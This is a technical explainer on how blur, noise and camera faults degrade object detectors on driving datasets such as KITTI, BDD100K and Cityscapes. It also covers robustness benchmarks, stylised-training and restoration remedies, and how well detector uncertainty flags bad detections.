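### What the standard corruptions do to an image

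Most tests use operations from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Its 15 corruptions, each with five severity levels, are three types of noise, four of blur, four that imitate weather or lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic distortion). Many of the original operations worked only on square images of fixed sizes, so a team at the University of Tübingen adapted them to images of any shape for *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* and released the code as the imagecorruptions package.

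The noise operations treat an image as a grid of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). Gaussian noise adds a random number with standard deviation σ to every value, then sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. With a σ of 0.18, a value of 0.5 ends up between 0.32 and 0.68 about two thirds of the time.

Shot noise simulates the random arrival of photons. It replaces a pixel value x with a random count whose average is c · x, then divides the count by c. A smaller c simulates fewer photons and makes the image grainier. The standard deviation is √(x/c), so dark areas get less noise than bright ones in absolute terms but more relative to their brightness. With c = 12, the standard deviation is 0.20 for a value of 0.5 and 0.065 for a value of 0.05. At 0.05 the noise is larger than the signal, so the folds and edges of a black coat disappear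 sooner than those of a white one.

Impulse noise sets a random share of the values to 0 or 1 and leaves the rest alone, much as defective sensor elements would.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, using a grid of weights called a kernel. Defocus blur uses a disc-shaped kernel because an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disc. Motion blur averages copies of the image shifted along a line, in a random direction within 45 degrees of horizontal. Glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels at random and smooths the result, which resembles a view through frosted glass. Zoom blur averages the image with enlarged copies of itself, as if the camera had moved forward during the exposure.

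| Corruption | Parameter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | σ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | c | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | share of values replaced | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| Defocus blur | disc radius (pixels) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Motion blur | σ of the smear (pixels) | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
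| Glass blur | longest swap (pixels) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Zoom blur | largest enlargement (approximate) | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |

The level numbers rank the settings of a single corruption, and level 3 noise is not necessarily as strong as level 3 blur.

The code sets blur widths in pixels, mostly regardless of image size, which matters for driving images. YAMLE, a machine-learning library with its own adaptation of the ImageNet-C code, uses smaller discs for tiny images but the radii in the table for images of 65 pixels or more. At level 5 the disc is 20 pixels across, which is 9% of the width of a typical 224-pixel classifier image but only 1.6% of the width of a BDD100K frame.

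Zoom blur differs because the smear grows with distance from the image centre. At level 1, it smears an object 500 pixels from the centre of a BDD100K frame over about 50 pixels, and an object 50 pixels from the centre over about 5. A distant car straight ahead is therefore blurred much less than a pedestrian on the kerb.

Motion blur in imagecorruptions also shifts the image content, because all the copies it blends lie on the same side of the original, with weights that follow half of a bell curve. The average shift is about 0.8σ, which is 2.4 pixels at level 1 and about 12 pixels at level 5, but the labelled boxes stay where they were. If a detector finds a narrow object and draws its box around the middle of the smear, the evaluation may count the box as a false detection. This mismatch probably causes part of the measured drop in detection quality under strong motion blur.

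### The same blur on a near car and a distant pedestrian

In an image from KITTI's camera, an object one metre wide and one metre away would be about 720 pixels wide. At that scale, a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall measures about 130 × 108 pixels at 10 metres, and a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.75 metres tall measures about 7 × 25 pixels at 50 metres.

Suppose the pedestrian is uniformly dark and the background uniformly bright. After defocus blur, the pixel in the middle of the body is an average over a disc, part of which may now lie on the background. If the body has width w and the disc has radius r, the share of the disc on the body is

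share = (2/π) · [ a · √(1 − a²) + arcsin a ], with a = w / (2r)

as long as a is below 1. When a is 1 or more, the whole disc fits inside the body. This share is also the fraction of the original contrast that survives.

| Level | Disc width (pixels) | Disc width relative to the car | Disc width relative to the pedestrian | Contrast left in the middle of the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5% | 83% | 100% |
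| 2 | 8 | 6% | 111% | 96% |
| 3 | 12 | 9% | 167% | 72% |
| 4 | 16 | 12% | 222% | 55% |
| 5 | 20 | 15% | 278% | 45% |

The middle of the car keeps all its contrast at every level. The pedestrian loses more than half at level 5, and finer parts lose contrast at much lower levels. A leg 15 centimetres wide covers about 2 pixels. Its contrast falls to 45% at level 1, and blurred legs make a pedestrian look a lot like a post.

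The same error in box placement also lowers IoU more for small objects. If blur leads the detector to draw one side of the box 4 pixels too far in, the car's IoU is still 0.97, but the pedestrian's drops to 0.44, below the 0.5 that KITTI requires.

Noise has a similar effect for a different reason. The car covers about 14,000 pixels and the pedestrian about 180. Averaging over n pixels divides random noise by √n, so a detector could estimate the car's average brightness about nine times more precisely than the pedestrian's. It can also use context, such as a pavement or a crossing, but it has far fewer pixels from which to recover the pedestrian's shape.

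### The Tübingen benchmark of 2019

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* applied all 15 corruptions at all five levels to three sets of test images. Two contain everyday photographs (PASCAL VOC and COCO), and the third, Cityscapes, contains street scenes. The detectors had trained on ordinary images only. To summarise the 75 results per dataset, the Tübingen team defined the mean performance under corruption (mPC) and the relative performance under corruption (rPC):

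mPC = (1/15) · Σ_c (1/5) · Σ_s P(c, s)

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

P(c, s) is the AP on images with corruption c at level s. On Cityscapes, a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 base network fell from 36.4 on clean images to a mean of 12.2 on corrupted ones, about a third of its clean score. It kept half its clean score on COCO (36.3 to 18.2) and 60% on PASCAL VOC (80.5 to 48.6).

The comparison of COCO with Cityscapes is the most informative because their clean scores are almost equal and both use COCO averaging. The team attributed the larger loss on Cityscapes to its many small objects, which fits the pedestrian example. The PASCAL VOC figure looks better partly because its score requires an IoU of only 0.5, so a box that blur has shifted by a few pixels often still counts as correct.

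These averages cover all 15 corruptions, only seven of which are blur or noise. The other eight include fog and a change in brightness, which can harm detection much less. How much a corruption changes the pixels is a poor predictor of how much it harms detection. On PASCAL VOC, the detector did slightly better on the corruptions that changed pixel values more (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness changes alter every pixel but leave edges and shapes in place, whereas impulse noise alters few pixels but severely harms detection.

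The benchmark also tested whether better detectors are more robust. The table shows some of the results on COCO.

| Detector | Base network | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (64×4d) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
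| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 (64×4d) | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 |

A stronger base network improved Faster R-CNN about equally on clean and corrupted images. Moving from ResNet-50 to the largest ResNeXt added 5.0 points on clean images and 5.2 under corruption. Cascade R-CNN, whose detection head refines boxes in several steps, added 4.1 points on clean images but only 1.9 under corruption. The team attributes this smaller gain to the head's inability to extract information that the base network failed to encode. Adding deformable convolutions, whose filters adapt their shape to the image, to the base network also improved detection, bringing the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN to 40.0 on clean images and 22.4 under corruption.

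Under blur, the loss in points differed between base networks, whereas under the other corruptions it was roughly the same for all of them. The average gain from a stronger network is therefore not a reliable estimate of its gain under blur. One possible reason for the difference is that blur removes fine detail that gives larger networks some of their advantage on clean images.

### Camera faults on BDD100K

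The Tübingen corruptions are generic image effects, whereas the 16 corruptions in BDD100K-C, a 2024 benchmark, imitate damage to a camera's sensor and to the later stages that turn the sensor's signal into a picture. The BDD100K-C team also applied its corruptions to COCO and called the result COCO-C, the same name the Tübingen team uses for its own corrupted COCO images. Scores on "COCO-C" from different papers may therefore refer to different corruptions.

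Only a few of the 16 operations concern blur or noise. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), which sorts them by cause and visible effect, classes damage to the focus motor as blur, and damage to either of two sensor types (CCD and CMOS) and failed correction of bad pixels as noise. Most of the others, such as a faulty white balance or a loose cable, affect colour, brightness or data transfer. None of the operations covers motion blur from a moving car or pedestrian. The sensor noise is also fairly mild. The paper's measurements on COCO images imply a typical change in pixel value of 0.16 to 0.19 at level 5, compared with 0.29 for standard Gaussian noise.

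The BDD100K-C study tested twelve detectors from three families: two-stage, one-stage and transformer. It found that the corruptions threatened all kinds of detectors, and that colour changes were especially harmful. Blur and noise are therefore only part of the problem for a damaged camera, and a detector's average over the 16 corruptions depends heavily on how it handles colour.

A high mAP on clean images did not guarantee robustness. In the Tübingen results, Cascade R-CNN with ResNet-50 scored higher than Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 on clean COCO images (40.4 against 38.5) but lower under corruption (20.1 against 20.9). *Robust Onion*, however, found that robustness to synthetic corruption rose roughly in line with accuracy across six open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects that a user names in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. The ranking of the detectors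 stayed the same. Both findings can hold, because a trend across detectors that differ widely in accuracy is a poor guide to choosing between two that score within a few points of each other.

The team recommended one-stage detectors for systems that have to work across different kinds of scene, but one-stage and two-stage detectors were more likely than transformers to miss objects under the corruptions. In a car, this tendency to miss objects may matter more, since a missed pedestrian is usually worse than a false alarm, although AP does not make that distinction. Existing methods for making detectors more robust had limited effect against these corruptions.

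A test on wildfire images suggests that the advantage of transformers is not general. *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Wildfire Prediction Models* (2024) added increasing noise to whole images and compared a transformer, RT-DETR-l, with a smaller one-stage detector, YOLOv8n. The transformer was less robust to the noise. At a noise level of 0.21, its damage score, which levels off near 100, was 86.5, compared with 50.8 for YOLOv8n. Noise also caused both detectors to mistake clouds for smoke, and RT-DETR-l reported smoke even where there were no clouds. Smoke has no firm outline, so the result may differ for cars.

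### Newer detectors

Detectors have improved a great deal on clean images since Faster R-CNN appeared in 2015. Becker and colleagues tested four newer ones on the 5,000 COCO validation images: three one-stage detectors (YOLOv9-m, YOLOv10-m and YOLO11-m) and the transformer RT-DETR-l. All four had been trained on ordinary COCO images. Becker and colleagues applied 59 operations to the validation images, one at a time and at five levels each, including 19 in the ImageNet-C style and the 16 camera faults.

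In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the same team ran these detectors on COCO with mixed corruptions. Each image kept the same type of corruption across all five levels, so differences between levels reflected the corruption's strength. AP fell steadily with each level for all four detectors, including the transformer. The team also compared individual corruptions on YOLOv10-m. The losses in AP varied widely, and the ImageNet-C operations generally lowered AP more than operations from research on how people perceive image quality. ImageNet-C is meant to disrupt the structures that a network relies on, whereas the perceptual set is meant to imitate plausible losses of quality, which often leave objects intact.

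*YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) reports that, on COCO, YOLO models had the most trouble with noise and strong blur and the least with mild blur and changes in brightness. On the researchers' own, simpler dataset, blurred images were among the easiest, while intense noise and changes in brightness did the most harm. The researchers suggest that objects remain easier to identify in less complex images. A street with overlapping cars, signs and pedestrians is closer to COCO in complexity.

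The robotics study also shows that the order of processing matters. The researchers added noise to their own images before shrinking them to the detector's input size, and the shrinking averaged some of it away. For example, halving the width and height of a 1280-pixel BDD100K frame by averaging turns every four pixels into one, which halves the σ of independent noise. Gaussian noise of level 4 (0.26) then becomes 0.13, close to level 2. If the noise is added after shrinking, the detector receives the full 0.26. Two studies can therefore report the same dataset, corruption and level but test quite different images. Shrinking does not lessen blur in this way, because it reduces the smear and the pedestrian by the same factor.

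*OD-VIRAT* (2025) tested detectors on corrupted images from surveillance cameras. At level 5, the strongest level, RetinaNet's mAP fell to roughly a third under both Gaussian noise and motion blur. Deformable DETR, a transformer, lost about as much. These images may be a harsh test because surveillance cameras often view people from far away.

Most of this newer evidence comes from COCO or from surveillance and robotics, not from corrupted KITTI or BDD100K. It indicates that current detectors still lose accuracy steadily as blur and noise increase, but it doesn't show how much of its score a current detector would keep on blurred KITTI images. The 33% of its score that Faster R-CNN kept on corrupted Cityscapes is not a reliable estimate of this, because Faster R-CNN is an older detector and the figure also averages over fog, frost and compression.

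### Training on altered images

The Tübingen team also tested a remedy that uses none of the test corruptions. They used a style transfer algorithm to repaint every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This preserved the shapes of objects but made their textures unreliable, so the detector had to learn to recognise cars more by outline and less by texture. The team trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary images, stylised images, or both.

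| Test images | Training images | Clean score | mPC | Share kept (rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | ordinary | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| PASCAL VOC | stylised | 68.0 | 50.0 | 73.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 69.9% |
| COCO | ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| COCO | stylised | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| COCO | both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |
| Cityscapes | ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
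| Cityscapes | stylised | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| Cityscapes | both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

Training on both the original images and their stylised copies gave the best score under corruption on all three datasets. The gain was largest on Cityscapes, where mPC rose by 41% and the clean score hardly changed, but the detector there still lost more than half of its clean score under corruption. Adding the stylised copies doubled the number of training images and probably the number of training steps. Longer training alone is unlikely to explain the gain, though, because the clean scores did not rise.

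In the COCO rows, training only on stylised images raised rPC, the share of clean performance kept under corruption, from 50% to 66%, but the score on corrupted images fell from 18.2 to 14.1. rPC rose only because the clean score fell by a larger proportion. Readers therefore need the absolute score to judge a claim that a method "retains more performance" under blur.

Stylising only the images used to pre-train the base network was less effective. With an older version of Faster R-CNN, it raised mPC from 45.7 to at most 50.6 on PASCAL VOC and from 15.5 to at most 16.2 on COCO.

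A more obvious remedy is to train on blurred and noisy images. This works for the corruption used in training, but *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* cites earlier research on classifiers in which training on one type of corruption did not improve performance on others. A detector trained on Gaussian noise may therefore gain nothing under motion blur. So the benchmark's rules forbid training on any of its 15 corruptions, and provide four others, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur, for tuning a method before the final test.

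A corruption left out of training can still resemble the training images. Some augmentation methods overlay several slightly shifted or rotated copies of an image, and the result looks much like motion blur. A network trained this way can do well on motion blur without any blur filter in its training, but motion blur is not really an unseen corruption for that network.

For driving, training with realistic imitations of the expected problem seems more useful than training with generic noise. *Edge-Assisted Object Perception for Autonomous Vehicles under Challenging Exposure and Blur Conditions* (Wang, Yao and Shi) describes an experiment in which researchers added synthetic rain and windscreen drops to KITTI training images. This worked better on real rain images than training with Gaussian or salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise.

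Wang, Yao and Shi used real images rather than synthetic ones. They drove a test car with seven cameras through residential areas, local streets and highways, collected 10,000 images, and selected 800 with moderate to severe blur or poor exposure. They used 640 for training and 160 for testing, and labeled only cars and trucks. Their modified YOLO, which adds transformer components to the base network, detected objects better than YOLOv8 and YOLO11 did. The result may not carry over to other vehicles, because the test set had only 160 images and came from the same car and cameras as the training images. The test also did not cover pedestrians, the group with the greatest predicted loss in the kernel example.

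### Restoring the image first

One can try to remove the blur before detection instead of changing the detector. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025), YOLOv8 scored 50.8 under motion blur, and 80.1 when the restoration network ConvIR processed the images first. The study's own method reached 82.3. It limits how much a slight change in the image can change the output, so that small flaws left by the restoration don't grow into detection errors.

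The gain of about 30 points is far larger than any gain from stylised training, but the conditions were much easier. The researchers built matching training and validation sets for each type of degradation and retrained every method for each one, so the restoration network was always tested on the type it had been trained on. A car's camera images may show defocus, motion blur and grain within the same minute, sometimes in the same frame. The test images were also not driving scenes.

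In one comparison under synthetic fog, training detectors on foggy images worked better than restoring the images before detection, at least for keeping accuracy steady across fog densities. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) tested three sizes of YOLO11 on images of drones. The detectors trained only on clear images had the lowest average mAP in fog, and their scores varied most with its density. Restoring the foggy images raised the average and reduced the variation, but the scores stayed below those on clear images. Including foggy images in training also raised the average and reduced the variation. Fog lowers contrast over large areas and smears edges less than blur does, so the two remedies might rank differently for motion blur.

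The restoration network also adds processing time to every frame, and it can only leave a sharp frame unchanged or make it worse. A car could run the network only when needed, but that would require a monitor that recognises degraded images.

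## Uncertainty and errors on unaltered KITTI and BDD100K images

A detector's uncertainty could help a car recognise degraded images if it rises when detections get worse. Researchers testing this on KITTI and BDD100K have mostly used unaltered images. Some of these are dark or grainy and many show partly hidden objects, so the tests can show whether uncertainty increases with error in ordinary driving. But nobody controlled how much blur or noise the images contain, so the results are weaker evidence about blur and noise.

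### Eight uncertainty methods on one detector

Feng and colleagues built eight probabilistic versions of RetinaNet and trained them on BDD100K to detect seven classes of vehicles and road users. They tested them on BDD100K's validation images and, without retraining, on KITTI's labelled images and 5,000 images that Lyft recorded in Palo Alto, California.

The versions estimate box uncertainty in different ways. Loss attenuation predicts a variance for every coordinate. BayesOD does too, but it statistically merges overlapping boxes on the same object instead of keeping only the highest-scoring one. Output redundancy leaves the detector unchanged and measures the spread of the duplicate boxes around an object. The "black box" version measures the spread of the final boxes from ten dropout passes. The remaining versions add dropout to loss attenuation or BayesOD, or combine five separately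 trained networks. The table gives results on BDD100K; lower values are better for both negative log-likelihoods (NLL).

| Version | mAP (%) | Class NLL | Box NLL | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RetinaNet | 28.6 | 0.70 | – | 22.0 |
| Output redundancy | 26.9 | 0.91 | 2,422 | 15.2 |
| Loss attenuation | 28.5 | 0.70 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| BayesOD | 28.7 | 0.70 | 13.1 | 9.8 |
| Loss attenuation with dropout | 27.5 | 0.74 | 15.4 | 2.6 |
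| BayesOD with dropout | 27.6 | 0.75 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| Ensemble, merged before duplicate removal | 29.2 | 0.71 | 15.2 | 6.1 |
| Ensemble, merged after duplicate removal | 29.2 | 0.69 | 15.2 | 3.4 |
| Black box | 28.1 | 0.69 | 2,807 | 2.5 |

The versions differ by little more than two points in mAP, but their box NLLs differ by a factor of over 200, so mAP is almost no guide to the quality of the uncertainty. The two versions that rely on scatter alone have very poor NLLs, which Feng and colleagues attribute to outliers and to clusters with too few independent boxes. The NLL becomes very large when the scatter is much smaller than the error. For example, if all the duplicates put an edge 4 pixels too far left and scatter by only 0.1 pixels, the NLL for that edge is about 800.

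Feng and colleagues think neither dropout nor ensembles improved the uncertainty estimates enough to justify the computation. They suggest that a training set of 70,000 images leaves little epistemic uncertainty. That may be true of images resembling the training set, so the results on KITTI and Lyft are more relevant to blur.

Those results cover only cars and people, the two classes that all three datasets define in the same way. With loss attenuation, mAP was 41.1% on BDD100K, 39.2% on KITTI and 6.0% on Lyft. The Lyft images are badly overexposed, with about 60% of pixels brighter than 250 out of 255, which makes them the closest thing in the study to a camera fault. But Feng and colleagues had to derive Lyft's two-dimensional boxes from three-dimensional labels, while BDD100K's annotators drew theirs directly on the image, so part of the drop may come from the labels.

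The measures of box uncertainty hardly changed on Lyft, even though detection had collapsed. Feng and colleagues say this is probably because they computed the box NLL and calibration error only for boxes with an IoU of at least 0.7, which excluded boxes that overexposure had shifted too far. Heavy blur would exclude the worst boxes in the same way, so a stable box NLL under blur would be equally hard to interpret.

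The detectors' class probabilities had a lower NLL on KITTI than on BDD100K, but a higher calibration error. The detectors gave more probability to the correct class, as one might expect with KITTI's cleaner images, but the probabilities matched the actual frequencies less well. On Lyft, both measures were worse than on BDD100K. Ensembles brought no substantial improvement on either unfamiliar dataset, and dropout generally made the uncertainty estimates worse.

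Feng and colleagues also measured how well the uncertainty separates correct detections from false ones. They used the minimum uncertainty error, which is the error rate at the best possible uncertainty cut-off when correct and false detections count equally. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For box uncertainty, only BayesOD got substantially below 0.48, so the predicted spread in the other versions was hardly any use for telling good boxes from bad ones. Later work on EfficientDet found much better separation, mainly after dividing the spread by box size.

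### Distance and occlusion, for camera and lidar

The factors that raise uncertainty depend on the sensor. Feng and colleagues compared the camera detector with a lidar detector that uses a top-down view of the scene, testing both on cars in KITTI. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. The table shows how aleatoric uncertainty correlates with a car's distance and with how much of the car is hidden. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

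| Sensor | Box uncertainty and distance | Class uncertainty and distance | Box uncertainty and occlusion | Class uncertainty and occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Lidar | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Distant cars return few laser points, which explains the lidar column for distance. Occlusion matters more to the camera because one car often covers the edge of another in an image, while the two are separate when seen from above. Even the camera's strongest correlation, 0.49, is modest. It means that a linear relation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in box uncertainty (0.49² ≈ 0.24). Image quality may account for some of the rest.

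Camera uncertainty may appear almost unrelated to distance partly because Feng and colleagues divided the total variance of each box by the length of its diagonal. Variance grows with the square of the standard deviation, so this does not fully remove the effect of size. For example, if a car's box has a diagonal of 169 pixels at 10 metres and 34 pixels at 50 metres, and the standard deviation of each coordinate is always 5% of the diagonal, the scaled value is 1.7 for the near car and 0.34 for the distant one. The distant car looks five times more certain, although its relative uncertainty is the same. Lidar boxes seen from above avoid this problem because a car has roughly the same size at any distance.

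More recent work on KITTI agrees with the lidar result. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026), a three-dimensional detector's predicted uncertainty and its position error both tended to increase with distance, as laser points became sparser and image details harder to distinguish. The relation was weaker for individual objects, whose errors also depend on viewpoint, size and occlusion.

### Spreads that were far too wide

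A car deciding how much room to leave needs accurate sizes for its uncertainties as well as the correct ranking. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues tested the sizes in 2023 by adding loss attenuation to EfficientDet-D0. On both KITTI and BDD100K, the interval of one predicted standard deviation either side of a predicted coordinate contained 99% of the true values, compared with the 68% expected if errors are normally distributed. Under that assumption, the predicted standard deviations would have been about 2.6 times too large.

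The detector also predicted smaller spreads on the validation images than on the training images, although its errors were larger on the validation images. This happened even though the two sets come from the same dataset and differ far less than a sharp image and a blurred one. The correlation between spread and error across the objects within one set can't reveal this kind of failure.

Recalibration had a large effect because the spreads were consistently too wide. The table compares isotonic regression with a single correction factor fitted in two ways. The isotonic regression uses separate curves for each class and coordinate and scales errors by object size. For box coordinates, the expected calibration error (ECE) compares the expected share of true values below each level of the predicted distribution with the actual share.

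| Recalibration | KITTI ECE | KITTI NLL | BDD100K ECE | BDD100K NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.384 | 3.22 | 0.323 | 3.69 |
| One factor, lowest NLL | 0.194 | 2.51 | 0.217 | 3.46 |
| One factor, closest to the absolute errors | 0.047 | 3.14 | 0.026 | 4.72 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.025 | 2.69 | 0.017 | 4.23 |

Isotonic regression nearly eliminated the calibration error (ECE), but on BDD100K it also raised the NLL from 3.69 to 4.23. This can happen because narrower spreads fit typical errors well but leave a minority of boxes with errors many times larger than their spread, which the NLL penalises heavily. The original spreads were too wide for most boxes but covered more of these large errors. Blur would probably increase the number of such boxes, so the detector with the lowest ECE on BDD100K is not necessarily the safest in a blurred scene.

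The figures after recalibration are also somewhat optimistic. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues fitted the curves on the validation images and apparently scored them on the same ones. They chose each object's curve by its true class and paired detections with labels by how close the boxes were, but the true classes and boxes aren't available to a car in traffic.

Scaling by object size improved calibration most for small objects. Compared with isotonic regression on plain pixel errors, it cut ECE to about a sixth for small objects, a half for medium ones and a third for large ones.

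### Occlusion, size and image quality

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues then averaged the four coordinate uncertainties of each object. On both datasets, this average was higher for smaller objects, occluded objects and boxes with a lower IoU. Within each class, it was also higher for false detections than for correct ones. Recalibration strengthened all these relations.

The relation between uncertainty and occlusion was weaker on BDD100K because of traffic lights and traffic signs. The detector gave these small objects about twice the uncertainty of other classes. Annotators marked 56,568 of them as visible and only 5,040 as occluded, so they raised the average uncertainty of visible objects for reasons unrelated to occlusion. Without these two classes, visible objects had 34% less uncertainty than occluded ones, or 40% less after recalibration.

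Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues' result on image quality bears most directly on blur and noise. They cropped the image region around every detection and scored it with BRISQUE (Blind/Referenceless Image Spatial Quality Evaluator). Unlike most simple quality measures, BRISQUE doesn't need an undamaged original for comparison, so it suits photographs that were already imperfect when taken.

Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik (2012), in *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain*, based it on a regularity in natural photographs. The method takes each pixel's brightness I, subtracts the weighted average μ of the surrounding 7 × 7 pixels, and divides by their standard deviation σ plus a small constant:

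normalised brightness = (I − μ) / (σ + 1)

Here σ is the standard deviation of brightness around a pixel, not the detector's uncertainty. A pixel with a brightness of 120, in surroundings with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 19, gets the value 1. In an undamaged photograph, the pixel values closely follow a bell curve. Blur gives the curve a sharper peak and longer tails, because most pixels now resemble their neighbours while strong edges still stand out. White noise makes the tails lighter.

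BRISQUE fits a curve from a flexible family to these values and uses the curve's width and shape to measure the damage. It also multiplies each value by its neighbour's in each of four directions, because damage disturbs the regular pattern of signs between adjacent pixels. According to *Advanced Image Quality Assessment for Hand- and Fingervein Biometrics* (2023), these products add 16 more numbers, and the method computes everything at both the original size and a reduced one. A regression model trained on human quality ratings then turns the numbers into a score, according to *Learning QoE from Packet-Level Measurements in Encrypted Video Conferencing Traffic* (2026). Lower scores mean better quality.

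On both KITTI and BDD100K, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found that detections in regions with worse BRISQUE scores had higher localisation uncertainty. They interpret this as evidence that aleatoric uncertainty reflects noise in the data.

### Why this does not show a response to added blur

The study compares different objects, and a sharp-looking car may differ from a blurry-looking one in many ways besides image quality. Its results therefore don't establish that blurring its images would make the same detector more uncertain.

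Size is the most obvious of these. Suppose a detector predicts the same standard deviation, 2.6 pixels, for every box. Dividing this by box width makes objects of different sizes comparable and gives the relative uncertainties in the table. The BRISQUE scores are invented, on the assumption that small, distant cars look worse.

| Distance of the car | Box width (pixels) | Relative uncertainty | BRISQUE, original image | BRISQUE, blurred image | Relative uncertainty, blurred image |
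|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 130 | 2% | 20 | 45 | 2% |
| 20 metres | 65 | 4% | 28 | 50 | 4% |
| 50 metres | 26 | 10% | 44 | 60 | 10% |

This detector's uncertainty rises with the BRISQUE score among both the original and the blurred images. The correlation comes entirely from distance, and blurring a car does not change the detector's uncertainty about it. Real detectors do better, but sorting objects by BRISQUE score alone would not reveal the difference.

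BRISQUE itself may also respond to size, because it was designed for whole photographs. *Discovering Limitations of Image Quality Assessments with Noised Deep Learning Image Sets* (Dai, 2022) tested it on small images, where lower scores indicate better quality. Adding Gaussian noise lowered the average score from 43.5 to 42.2 on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, and from 53.4 to 45.5 on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST. The paper suggests low resolution as one explanation, since BRISQUE was trained on much larger images. The pedestrian at 50 metres from the earlier example covers about 7 × 25 pixels. At half that size, the region would be narrower than the 7-pixel window that BRISQUE uses to normalise brightness, so BRISQUE may be a poor measure of blur for the objects that blur harms most.

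A third difficulty, independent of size, is that the detector learned its spreads from images with the same share of grain and haze as the test images. It would have to extrapolate to an added blur much stronger than anything in KITTI. The BDD100K detector should have an advantage, because many of its training images show night scenes and are probably somewhat blurred or noisy. The correlation is therefore fair evidence about the kind of degradation that BDD100K already contains, but weak evidence about anything stronger.

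Comparing only objects of the same class, size and occlusion would rule out some of these alternatives. Ruling them all out requires blurring the same object by a known amount and checking whether its uncertainty rises with its error.

### Throwing out uncertain detections

If false detections tend to be more uncertain, software could delete the most uncertain detections. But correct and false detections overlap in uncertainty, so any cut-off also deletes correct ones. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the user set a budget for this loss. With a budget of 95%, the method finds the cut-off that keeps 95% of correct detections, then measures how many false ones it removes. A user more worried about false alarms can instead fix the share of false detections to remove and accept the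 resulting loss of correct ones.

The detector was again EfficientDet-D0, run on KITTI and BDD100K. Each detection's score was a weighted sum of its classification entropy and its localisation uncertainty, after recalibration and division by box size. An automatic search chose the weights. On KITTI, the method removed 72% of false detections with dropout and 71% without it. On BDD100K, it removed 38% either way. These are averages over six IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.75.

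For example, 1,000 correct detections on each dataset would correspond to 20 false detections on KITTI and 310 on BDD100K, since the study found false detections equal to 2% and 31% of the correct ones. The example also assumes that each detector missed 200 labelled objects. The method ranks the correct detections from least to most uncertain, sets the cut-off just above the uncertainty of the 950th, and deletes every detection with uncertainty above the cut-off.

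| | KITTI, before | KITTI, after | BDD100K, before | BDD100K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 | 950 |
| False detections | 20 | 6 | 310 | 192 |
| Missed objects | 200 | 250 | 200 | 250 |
| Precision | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.763 | 0.832 |
| Recall | 0.833 | 0.792 | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| F1 | 0.901 | 0.881 | 0.797 | 0.811 |

On KITTI, the method deletes 50 correct detections to get rid of 14 false ones. The removal rate of 72% looks far better than BDD100K's 38%, but it brings less benefit, because there was so little to remove. F1 falls on KITTI and rises on BDD100K. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues derive the condition for F1 to hold steady or improve:

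(1 − i) · (correct + false + missed) ≤ m · false

Here i is the share of correct detections kept and m is the share of false ones removed. In the KITTI example, the left side is 61 and the right side is 14. At the same removal rate, deletion would help only if the detector produced about 90 false detections instead of 20. In the study, KITTI met the condition only when a box needed an IoU of 0.8 to count as correct, which makes many ordinary detections count as false. BDD100K met it even at IoU thresholds below 0.5.

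Raising the share of correct detections kept from 95% to 98% roughly halved the number of false detections removed, because the remaining false detections lie where the two groups overlap.

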